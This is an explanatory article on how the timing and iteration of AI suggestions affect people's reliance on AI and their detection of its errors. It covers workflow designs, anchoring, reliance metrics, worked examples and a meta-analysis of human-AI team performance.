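# Timing and iteration in work with AI: effects on human reliance and error detection

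## What timing and iteration mean in work with AI

AI systems supply answers, drafts and finished actions to people who remain responsible for the result. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked suspicious spots, or a programmer reviews changes an AI system has made to twenty files. These people have to notice when the AI is wrong, and whether they do depends partly on what they see, when they see it, and what they can do about it.

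Reliance means letting an AI's output determine one's answer or action. It shows in behaviour, so a clerk who says in a survey that she distrusts the software but clicks "accept" on every case relies on it completely. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The error detection rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the person rejects or corrects. A good arrangement has to limit both overreliance and underreliance, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but make the AI useless.

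### Two separate questions

Timing is when a person receives the AI's output: before they have thought about the case, after they have settled on an answer, or only when they ask. Iteration is how many exchanges follow on the same piece of work. The two are easy to confuse because opening a chatbot tends to determine both. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians making diagnoses, separated them by giving some clinicians the AI's analysis as a first opinion and others as a second opinion, then letting both groups choose whether to question the AI.

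Handling many cases with AI is not the same as iterating with it. A clerk who reviews two hundred insurance claims, each with one AI verdict attached, has had two hundred single exchanges. She may be exhausted by the end, but she has never questioned a verdict or asked for another. In a long exchange, it is harder to separate what the person thought before the AI's input from what they thought after it. By the fifth turn, the first four have already influenced the person's opinion, and only what they wrote down before the first prompt is clearly their own.

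### Six arrangements

In an AI-first arrangement, the person sees the AI's answer before or while judging the case. For example, a bank clerk opens a loan application and finds a risk score at the top of the page. Researchers have studied this arrangement more than any other. Gomez and colleagues (2025) reviewed 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*. Of the 131 sequences they counted, 67 were AI-first, and in 28 the person answered first. In an AI-first arrangement, an auditor cannot easily tell how much the score influenced the clerk, because nobody knows what she would have decided without it.

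In the human-first order, a teacher marks an essay and enters a grade before she sees the grade the AI proposes. She can then change her grade or keep it, and the record shows which she did. Taking the AI's grade seriously requires effort because she has to return to an essay she had finished with. Gomez and colleagues liken this to resuming a task after an interruption. Researchers also call AI-first "concurrent", "AI-before" or "one-step", and human-first "sequential", "AI-after" or "two-step".

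With help on request, the person chooses when to see the AI's suggestion. A translator, for example, works through a letter alone and presses a key for a suggestion when he gets stuck on a phrase. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, treat this as a variation on human-first, because both encourage an initial judgement before the advice arrives. That holds if the translator tries the phrase first, but if he presses the key at every line without trying, he is working AI-first. He also has to decide, before seeing the suggestion, whether the AI is likely to do better than he would, and people can misjudge that in either direction.

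In an accept-or-override design, the person can only accept the AI's output or override it. For example, an expenses system marks a claim "reject", and a supervisor clicks to confirm or overturn that verdict. She can't ask for the reason or send the claim back with a correction, and the exchange ends with her click. The design doesn't determine when she sees the verdict. Usually she sees it immediately, but her employer could require her to enter her own first.

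Iterative steering means shaping an AI's output over several turns of instruction, questioning and revision. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for an email to customers, then ask for a more formal tone, added examples and finally a shorter version. *The collaboration code*, a study of conversations about job tasks, gives a similar example of what it calls task iteration. It distinguishes this from a feedback loop, in which the user brings error after error back to the AI until the code works. Although a feedback loop can run to many turns, the study classes it as automation, along with single instructions that involve little back-and-forth. The number of turns is therefore a poor measure of who is doing the thinking. Errors can also be easier to notice in a feedback loop, because broken code often produces an error message, while a false statement in an email to customers looks like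 any other sentence.

The last arrangement involves an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through many actions. A checkpoint is a point at which the agent stops until a person approves a plan or action. An agent asked to arrange a work trip might compare flights, draft an itinerary and stop before paying. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe more than one kind of checkpoint. "Action gating" requires explicit verification before the agent takes a consequential step. In batch review, the agent completes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together. The timing of the checkpoint therefore affects whether the traveller reviews a plan before it is carried out or finished work that is already hard to undo.

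The traveller also has two jobs, because she wants the trip booked and is the only safeguard against a bad booking. Wanting the trip booked tempts her to rubber-stamp, which means approving outputs without a review that could have led to rejection. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) states that a gate a person passes routinely "supplies no oversight at all".

Products mix these arrangements. In a single afternoon, a coding tool may offer suggestions as the programmer types, answer questions in a side panel and run an agent that asks for permission. Anyone judging whether human review in such a tool is real needs to know which arrangement was in use when the decision was made.

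### How an answer on the screen affects judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. For example, a driver might follow the navigation system past a "road closed" sign that is in plain view.

Anchoring is the pull of the first answer seen or given on the final judgement. Suppose that a valuer would put a house at £340,000 on her own, but she sees an AI estimate of £400,000 first, inspects the house, and settles on £380,000. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual explanation, which is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but adjusting takes mental effort, and someone in a hurry may stop too early. The valuer may have checked everything she was meant to check, so a rule that tells people to check more may not prevent anchoring.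 This is one reason to distinguish it from automation bias.

A person's own first answer can also be an anchor. People who have already committed to an answer tend to give advice less weight than it deserves. Steyvers and Kumar cite research on advice between humans that attributes this to people's lack of access to the adviser's reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues add that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after spending time and effort on their own decision. Gomez and colleagues also point to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Asking people to answer first therefore makes their own answer the anchor instead of the AI's. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the person is right when the AI is wrong.

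Cognitive forcing is an interface step meant to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. The program may delay the answer for a few seconds, show it only when the user presses a button, or require the user to enter a judgement first. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Any benefit comes from changing how much thought users give to the information they already have, since these steps add none about the case. They also take time, which can be a serious drawback. Swaroop and colleagues point out that following a correct recommendation in an emergency room saves valuable time. A step that slows the doctor on every patient loses some of that time.

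### Where the question comes from

Psychologists were studying the timing of advice well before people could get advice from chatbots. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a paper on generative AI in creative teams, traces the idea to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995 and by Bonaccio and Dalal in 2006. The field's standard set-up is the judge-advisor system, in which the advisor can only inform the judge, who makes the final decision. In the common version, the judge answers, receives the advice and answers again, and the change between the two answers shows how much the advice influenced the judge. Human-first experiments with AI use almost exactly this design. Steyvers and Kumar caution that the parallel is imperfect. People may find an AI's advice harder to interpret than a colleague's, and they usually lack the personal relationship with an AI that affects whether they listen to a colleague.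 An AI can also attach a confidence figure to each answer.

Hospitals that use software to mark suspicious areas on scans face the same choice. The radiologist can see the marks from the start or read the unmarked scan first. The terms "one-step" and "two-step" workflow come from *Who goes first?*, a 2022 paper on clinical imaging by Fogliato and colleagues. Scans suit this kind of research because a biopsy or a later examination can often show whether a reading was correct.

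A third line of thought comes from industrial control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft. It begins with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate what they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks. The remaining tasks are the hard ones, which are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

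Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have lost them. It also requires a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but an operator who must respond to a sudden alarm does not have that time. Monitoring is also difficult. According to vigilance research she cited, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

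Bainbridge's most serious objection was that the monitor's task is impossible, even for an operator who never tires. The company installed the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator, then asked the operator to check them. He cannot follow its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis he could accept or refuse the computer's decisions if human judgement was not good enough to make them.

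Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and go further, arguing that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. Their paper is a position paper, and an argument about control rooms does not automatically apply to work with AI. Bainbridge's operator watches a process where almost nothing happens, while a user approving an agent's actions may face a constant stream of requests, and a writer reworking a draft with a chatbot is busy the whole time. Her argument fits agents with checkpoints better than it fits iterative steering.

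### Two opposed expectations

Bainbridge gives some reason to hope that iteration helps. She described the paradox that automation gives the operator a task that only someone in active control of the process could perform. A person who steers a draft through six versions has at least some of that control. Michelle Vaccaro, a researcher at MIT, makes a more recent case for iteration in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Earlier AI systems mostly completed specific tasks, she argues, whereas people can draft, edit and rework with generative AI, and it can adapt to their feedback as they go. Steyvers and Kumar likewise see promise in systems that let the user ask, in ordinary language, why the AI reached its prediction. On this view, people find errors because they read what they are about to revise and ask about what looks odd. An event planner who asks why a budget has no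 line for insurance has found an omission that she might have missed if she had only clicked "approve".

The opposite expectation is that the same six versions give the AI six chances to persuade the person. The first draft sets the frame, and the person may use the later turns only to polish it, improving the wording of a paragraph that should not be there. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and warn that tired overseers may accept any fluent rationale. They question whether people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a plan with many steps.

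Expertise may not protect people either. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* raises the concern that experts already defer to AI on the decisions that matter, perhaps without knowing it. These decisions often have more than one defensible answer and no later test that would reveal a mistake. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), which is based on that paper, describes the usual assumption that experts still make these decisions while the agent writes the code and runs the numbers.

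Under both expectations, people could agree with the AI more often after a long exchange. They may agree because the exchange exposed errors that the AI then corrected, or because it wore them down. To distinguish between these explanations, studies need to include cases where the AI is known to be wrong and measure whether further turns make people more likely to notice. They also need cases where the AI is right, because a long argument can lead people to reject correct answers.

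## Measuring reliance and error detection

Accuracy alone can hide how well people check an AI. Suppose an AI decides whether each of 100 insurance claims is valid and gets 80 right. The insurer tries two workflows for staff to review the decisions. In workflow A, staff catch 5 of the AI's 20 errors and wrongly reject 4 of its right answers. In workflow B, they catch 12 errors and wrongly reject 11 right answers. Each decision is yes or no, so overturning a wrong one corrects it. Workflow A therefore ends with 80 − 4 + 5 = 81 correct decisions, and workflow B with 80 − 11 + 12 = 81.

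Each workflow leaves 19 wrong decisions. In workflow A, 15 of them are AI errors that staff accepted. In workflow B, 8 are AI errors that staff accepted, and staff introduced the other 11.

| Measure | Formula | Workflow A | Workflow B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | wrong AI answers rejected ÷ all wrong AI answers | 5/20 = 25% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Overreliance rate | wrong AI answers followed ÷ all wrong AI answers | 15/20 = 75% | 8/20 = 40% |
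| Underreliance rate | right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers | 4/80 = 5% | 11/80 = 14% |
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers | 91/100 = 91% | 77/100 = 77% |

The difference matters most when the AI gets worse. Suppose a new type of claim doubles the AI's errors to 40 in 100, and staff go on rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Workflow A drops to 67 correct decisions and workflow B to about 76. The choice also depends on what happens after a rejection. If the claim only goes to a senior colleague, a wrong rejection takes a few minutes to resolve, and workflow B catches seven more errors with little extra work.

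The agreement rate is the easiest of these figures to collect because it does not require knowing the right answers. It can still reveal a problem. Staff in workflow A agreed with the AI in 91 cases, so an insurer that knows the AI is right in only 80 can work out that staff accepted at least 11 errors. An agreement rate of 80% would be much less informative, because staff who rejected 20 answers at random would also reach it, and they would catch only about 4 errors.

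Estimating an error detection rate precisely requires a large number of errors. If people catch 5 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%, and if they catch 12 of 20, it runs from about 39% to 78%. Better AI makes fewer natural errors, so evaluators need longer to collect enough of them, which is one reason to use planted errors.

### What a first judgement adds

An AI-first workflow can supply all four measures in the table if someone later establishes the right answers. Two other common measures require the answer the person gave before seeing the AI's, which only a human-first workflow records.

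The switch rate is the number of first answers that people changed to match the AI's, divided by the number that differed from the AI's. The weight of advice does the same job for numerical estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the valuer in the earlier anchoring example had written down her £340,000 estimate before seeing the AI's £400,000, her move to £380,000 would give a weight of advice of 40,000 ÷ 60,000, or about 0.67. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure is unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice and undefined when the two are equal. It also doesn't show whether she was right to move; if the house sells for £350,000, for example, she moved too far.

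If staff don't record an answer before seeing the AI's, their agreement with it may be a coincidence. Workflow B let 8 errors through. Staff may have abandoned a right answer because of the AI all 8 times, or they might have made the same 8 mistakes without it. Suppose first answers had shown that staff made 6 of the mistakes independently and abandoned a right answer in the other 2 cases. The insurer would then know that its main problem was staff making the same mistakes as the AI, and that protecting them from its influence would prevent only 2 of the 8 errors.

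*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) defines the "match rate" as the share of first answers that already match the AI's. Participants judged whether university students would graduate or drop out. They agreed with the AI in 73% of decisions, but those who answered before seeing its advice changed their minds in only 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Much of the agreement therefore existed before participants saw the advice.

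Researchers disagree about whether a shared mistake should count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found two main approaches, each used in ten of them. The traditional approach counts every wrong answer the person ends up following, as the table above does. The other, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, considers only cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, reliance cannot be inferred when they are the same. This approach uses two rates:

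- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice.
- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice.

In the imagined breakdown of workflow B, staff had a right first answer in 14 of the AI's 20 error cases and kept it in 12, so their relative self-reliance is 86%, but their error detection rate is still 60%. The first figure is useful for studying the AI's influence, but judging whether review protects customers requires the second, because a customer with a wrongly refused claim is no better off if the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake independently. Readers comparing studies have to check the denominator, since the overreliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix uses another one, all cases of initial disagreement.

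Of the 22 studies, 20 asked participants for a decision before showing them the AI's advice. The detailed evidence on reliance therefore comes mostly from human-first experiments, although AI-first designs are more common in research on AI-assisted decisions overall. Asking for a first answer also changes the workflow being studied. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, for instance, people who answered first followed wrong advice more often.

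When people's first answers weren't recorded, a control group can partly substitute for them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets, some of which had no first answers from the people who saw the AI's advice. For those datasets, they compared these people with others who judged the same cases alone. Suppose that 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 25% of the people who see its answer do. The advice has reduced disagreement by 15 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 38%. An employer could make the same estimate by withholding the AI's answer on a random sample of cases. However, this estimate applies to the group and cannot show whether a particular reviewer switched to the AI's answer on a particular case.

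### Sensitivity and response bias

Staff in workflow B reject more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong answers than staff in workflow A. They might be better at spotting errors or just more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these explanations.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, so she has to set a threshold and reject whatever lies above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart right and wrong answers are in her impressions. Response bias, written c, is where she puts the threshold. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the standard formulas to checking AI work:

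d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and F is the share of correct content she wrongly changes. In the insurer's case, these are the error detection rate and the underreliance rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. With these formulas, a higher c means she is more reluctant to reject.

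Workflow A has a d′ of about 0.97 and a c of 1.16, and workflow B has a d′ of about 1.35 and a c of 0.42. Staff in workflow B are therefore more willing to reject answers and better at telling which ones are wrong. If the insurer only told staff in workflow A to be as suspicious as those in workflow B, they would catch 10 or 11 errors but wrongly reject about 15 right answers, and their score would fall to about 76. They need help recognising errors, such as better access to the claim documents.

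The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how harmful a missed error is compared with a wrong rejection. If the two are equally harmful and the AI is right four times out of five, then under Peh and colleagues' formula the reviewer should reject an answer only when her impression is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. Staff with workflow B's sensitivity would then score about 84, but they would catch only about 7 of the 20 errors. An employer who rewards accuracy may therefore give staff an incentive to let errors through. If a missed error is instead four times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the best threshold is neutral, with a c of 0.

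Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, also point out that a test that scores only the errors caught would give full marks to a candidate who changed every sentence. They recommend placing true but surprising statements alongside the errors and scoring whether people leave them unchanged. Such tests contain few errors, so perfect scores are common, but z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. The usual correction adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, so catching 3 errors out of 3 becomes 3.5 out of 4.

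Berger and colleagues use the same theory but count following correct advice as a hit, which reverses the sign of c, so a positive value means reluctance to take advice. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a clear bias against changing one's answer. People also rejected most of the correct advice, so the 80% figure alone could make them seem better at detecting bad advice than they were.

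People are sometimes right to lean towards the AI's judgment. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person working with an alarm system should accept weaker evidence of a threat when the system has sounded the alarm and require stronger evidence when it has not.

### Comparing the pair with the best it could do

A score of 81 is hard to interpret without knowing what the AI and the insurer's staff would each score alone. The AI alone scores 80. If staff would score 70 alone, both workflows beat the better of the two by one point. If staff would score 85 alone, giving them the AI's answers has made them worse. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who answered first were right 67% of the time before they saw the advice. Final accuracy across all participants was 73%, the same as the AI's. The advice seems to have helped the participants,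 but the university could have used the AI without them and got the same accuracy.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction in how researchers interpret such results. When a person and an AI together do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the mistakes came from following the AI when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that this contradiction arises because researchers usually define appropriate reliance by the outcome of each decision. A person who follows an AI that is right 95% of the time has made a sensible choice even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

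They define reliance as a probability instead:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the person's own answer)

They then ask how often an ideal decision-maker would side with the AI if she had the same information and knew how reliable each party was on each kind of case. In their terms, a person over-relies if she sides with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if she does so less often. Following a single wrong answer is not enough to show over-reliance.

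For example, suppose a clerk and an AI each judge whether 100 invoices are payable, and every correct decision earns one point. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, and the AI is right on 20 of those. The AI alone therefore scores 80, and the clerk alone scores 70. Of the 30 disputed invoices, 12 are handwritten, and the clerk is right on 8 of those. The other 18 are printed, and the AI is right on 16.

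1. The baseline is the better of the two working alone, which is 80.
2. An ideal decision-maker trusts the clerk on handwritten invoices and the AI on printed ones. She scores 60 + 8 + 16 = 84, which is the benchmark. She sides with the AI in 18 of the 30 disputes, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%.
3. The clerk actually sides with the AI in 24 disputes, a level of 80%, and scores 81.
4. An ideal decision-maker who also had to side with the AI 24 times would choose all the printed invoices and six handwritten ones, and would expect to score 82.

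Working together could add at most 4 points to the baseline. The clerk gained one. She lost two by siding with the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and one by siding with it on the wrong invoices, which they call discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the AI less could recover the reliance loss. To recover the discrimination loss, she would need to learn that the AI struggles with handwriting.

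Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test, and suggested that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement, so no workflow could have shown much benefit from human review.

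The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. The main analysis assumes that the ideal decision-maker already knows the experimental data, which gives her some benefit of hindsight and probably exaggerates the discrimination loss. The conclusions still held when Guo and colleagues grouped similar cases to limit this effect. The framework also requires a first judgement and allows only a choice between two answers, so it does not fit a valuer who settles on a price between her own and the AI's.

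### Reported trust and actual reliance

Asking people how much they trust an AI is much easier than taking these measurements, but it is a poor substitute for them. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, 298 people each judged 15 students with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on 4 of them. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about how reliable and competent the AI seemed. Their trust scores had a correlation of 0.25 with both their agreement rates (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35) and their switch rates (0.09 to 0.39). Differences in reported trust therefore account for about 6% of the differences in either behaviour.

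The link between reported trust and reliance may be somewhat stronger than measured, because 15 decisions give only a rough measure of how much someone relies on an AI. But the two behavioural measures were equally rough and still correlated at 0.70. Participants who said they knew little about the subject also reported lower trust, yet they relied on the AI as much as everyone else, so an employer who only surveyed them would have wrongly concluded that they were more cautious.

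Questionnaires can also miss differences between workflows. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) compared several decision workflows and found no significant effect on reported trust. Designers can still use surveys to learn whether people will tolerate a tool, but not whether they catch its errors.

### Text and decisions without a right answer

Most of these measures assume that the AI's output is either right or wrong, but a report or a marketing plan can be partly right, and two good ones may have little in common. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely begun to develop reliance measures for generative AI.

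An evaluator can score parts of some open-ended work. In a summary, for example, she can check statements against the source and count the false ones that the editor left in and the true ones that the editor damaged. Larger tasks may divide into steps. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* measured reliance at the intermediate steps of a longer task and found that precise decisions at those steps were critical to an effective workflow.

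Where nothing can be marked, researchers can measure how far the final text resembles the AI's. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to write two pieces about an O. Henry short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. For the analytical piece the suggestion was a complete answer, and for the creative piece it was a set of key points. They compared the texts in four ways:

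- Word overlap is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either.
- Structural similarity compares words together with their grammatical roles.
- Similarity of meaning uses a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists.
- Sentiment match compares the positive, negative or neutral tone of the sentences.

Each measure can mislead if used alone. "The policeman arrested his old friend" and "The policeman warned his friend" share four of seven different words, for an overlap of 0.57, but they describe different events. Texts on the same subject also resemble each other even without copying. To account for this, Welzel and Vincent also compared the AI suggestion with unaided pieces, whose writers had never seen it. Similarity of meaning was 0.64 for these pieces and 0.68 for those by people who saw the suggestion,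 a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the unaided pieces, 0.68 might have looked like heavy copying.

Word overlap rose from 0.093 to 0.108, structural similarity from 0.025 to 0.042, and sentiment match from 0.040 to 0.092. These are small shifts in a small exploratory study, and the result for word overlap was borderline. Most of the effect came from the analytical piece. In the creative piece, only sentiment match rose significantly.

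The writers' own accounts do not fit this pattern. Of the 37 who said they had used the suggestion, 22 were describing the creative piece, where the measures detected the least. Writers most often said the suggestion had given them direction, and fewer mentioned its wording. If a writer takes her whole argument from a list of key points and puts it in her own words, these measures would largely miss it, so a low similarity score is weak evidence that she did her own thinking. Peh and colleagues suggest checking more directly by switching the AI off and asking people questions about the work they have just handed in.

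Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and distinguish it from overreliance. They had checked that the suggestions contained no errors, so borrowing from them may have improved the writing.

When a decision has several defensible answers, such as which of two good candidates to hire, an evaluator can still measure the AI's influence by randomly assigning which candidate it favours and seeing how much more often people choose that one. Switch rates and the weight of advice can also be calculated without a right answer. None of these measures can give an error detection rate, because that requires establishing that the AI was wrong.

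## Choosing between checking an AI's answer and producing the result together

An insurer can use an AI system in its claims department in at least two ways. The system can decide each claim, and a clerk then accepts or overrides the decision. Or it can extract the relevant facts from the documents and draft a letter to the customer, while the clerk decides what the letter should say. In the first workflow, the clerk can improve the result only by catching errors, whereas in the second she also produces part of it.

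### What 106 experiments found

The main evidence on this choice comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pools results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 qualified. They reported 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 separate results, or effect sizes.

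Vaccaro and colleagues mainly compared the human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone, the same baseline as in the earlier invoice example. They call a gain over people alone "human augmentation" and reserve "human-AI synergy" for pairs that beat both the human alone and the AI alone. They originally called human augmentation "weak synergy". According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer objected that this term could also apply to Google, Word or Photoshop.

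The analysis combined experiments that used different scales by calculating Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.

g = J × (pair's average − comparison average) ÷ standard deviation

J is a correction of about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the number of participants. It keeps small experiments from exaggerating an effect, but with 40 people it shrinks g by only 2%. If clerks using an AI get 77 claims out of 100 right, the AI alone gets 80, and the standard deviation is 13, then g is about −3 ÷ 13, or −0.23. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

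The pairs did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, giving these tasks entirely to the better of the two would have produced higher scores than pairing them.

Results varied widely around that average. In decision tasks scored on accuracy, people working with AI beat both the people alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. The average is a good reason to test a workflow against the AI alone, but it cannot predict how a particular workflow will do.

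An average score also counts all errors equally. A reviewer for the journal argued that people stay involved in high-stakes work such as radiology because of rare failures, which average performance does not capture. Suppose an AI makes two dangerous errors in 1,000 prescriptions. A pharmacist who catches both but wrongly overturns ten correct prescriptions lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 99.0%, yet the patients may be safer. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and suggested scores that weight errors by their severity. The argument still depends on the pharmacist catching the dangerous errors, and a pooled average cannot show whether that happens.

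### Who is better alone

The table gives the average g for several groups of results. The researchers estimated each column separately, so figures that should be identical differ slightly.

| Group of results | Number of effects | Pair against the better of the two | Pair against people alone | Pair against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
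| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Decision: two options | 132 | −0.53 | 0.56 | −0.17 |
| Decision: several categories | 180 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Decision: a number | 24 | −0.81 | 0.91 | −0.77 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |

People working with an AI usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews that might be fake, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than they would have scored by accepting all of its answers.

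In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the hotel review task, where participants who scored 55% had little more than guesses to compare with the AI's answers. It also resembles Bainbridge's objection to asking an operator to check a computer that makes better decisions than the operator does. If the hypothesis is right, an accept-or-override workflow that helps today could start to lower accuracy when the employer installs a better AI.

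### Why creation tasks came out better

Vaccaro and colleagues classed a task as a decision if people chose from a set of options or gave a number, and as creation if they gave an open response. On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone on decision tasks (g = −0.27, −0.44 to −0.10) and better on creation tasks (g = 0.19, −0.09 to 0.48). Only 34 effects, or 9% of the total, came from creation tasks. Their interval runs from a very small loss to a medium gain, so these results do not establish that pairs beat both people and AI at creation. There is stronger evidence that the two kinds of task differ (p = 0.006).

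Their explanation is that creation tasks let a person and an AI divide the work usefully. An illustrator may need a good idea for a picture, but much of the rest is routine detail that an AI can fill in. Many documents similarly combine a few points that need knowledge or insight with a lot of standard wording. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

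A simpler explanation, based on the table, is that creation tasks may have come out ahead mainly because the AI was still bad at them. Pairs outperformed people alone by similar amounts, 0.52 standard deviations for creation and 0.65 for decisions. But they outperformed the AI alone by 1.07 for creation and only 0.22 for decisions. Subtracting one column from the other gives a rough estimate that people were about half a standard deviation better than the AI at creation and about 0.4 worse at decisions.

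The results within decision tasks support the same conclusion. When people chose among several categories, the average g was 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39), close to the figure for creation tasks. Putting a picture into one of several categories involves no routine writing to hand over to an AI, but as in the creation tasks, the human-AI pairs did much better than the AI alone.

The creation result is also not evidence for iteration, because the researchers' category of open responses does not separate those that took one step from those that took twenty. In one experiment in the set, people edited an AI's summaries of posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's drafts (4.7) but worse than summaries people wrote alone (5.8).

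Text is also harder to score than a decision. A decision usually has a right answer, but judges often rate a text for overall quality, and that rating can rise while false statements remain. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with a language model produced better documentation, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%.

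The type of AI may also have contributed to the split. Pairs using simpler, "shallow" models had an average g of −0.59, compared with −0.02 for pairs using deep learning, the technology behind today's text and image generators. The average also rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test these factors in combination, so their data cannot show how much of the creation advantage comes from the task and how much from the AI.

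### What later analyses change

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and attributed part of the poor result to the experiments' design. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

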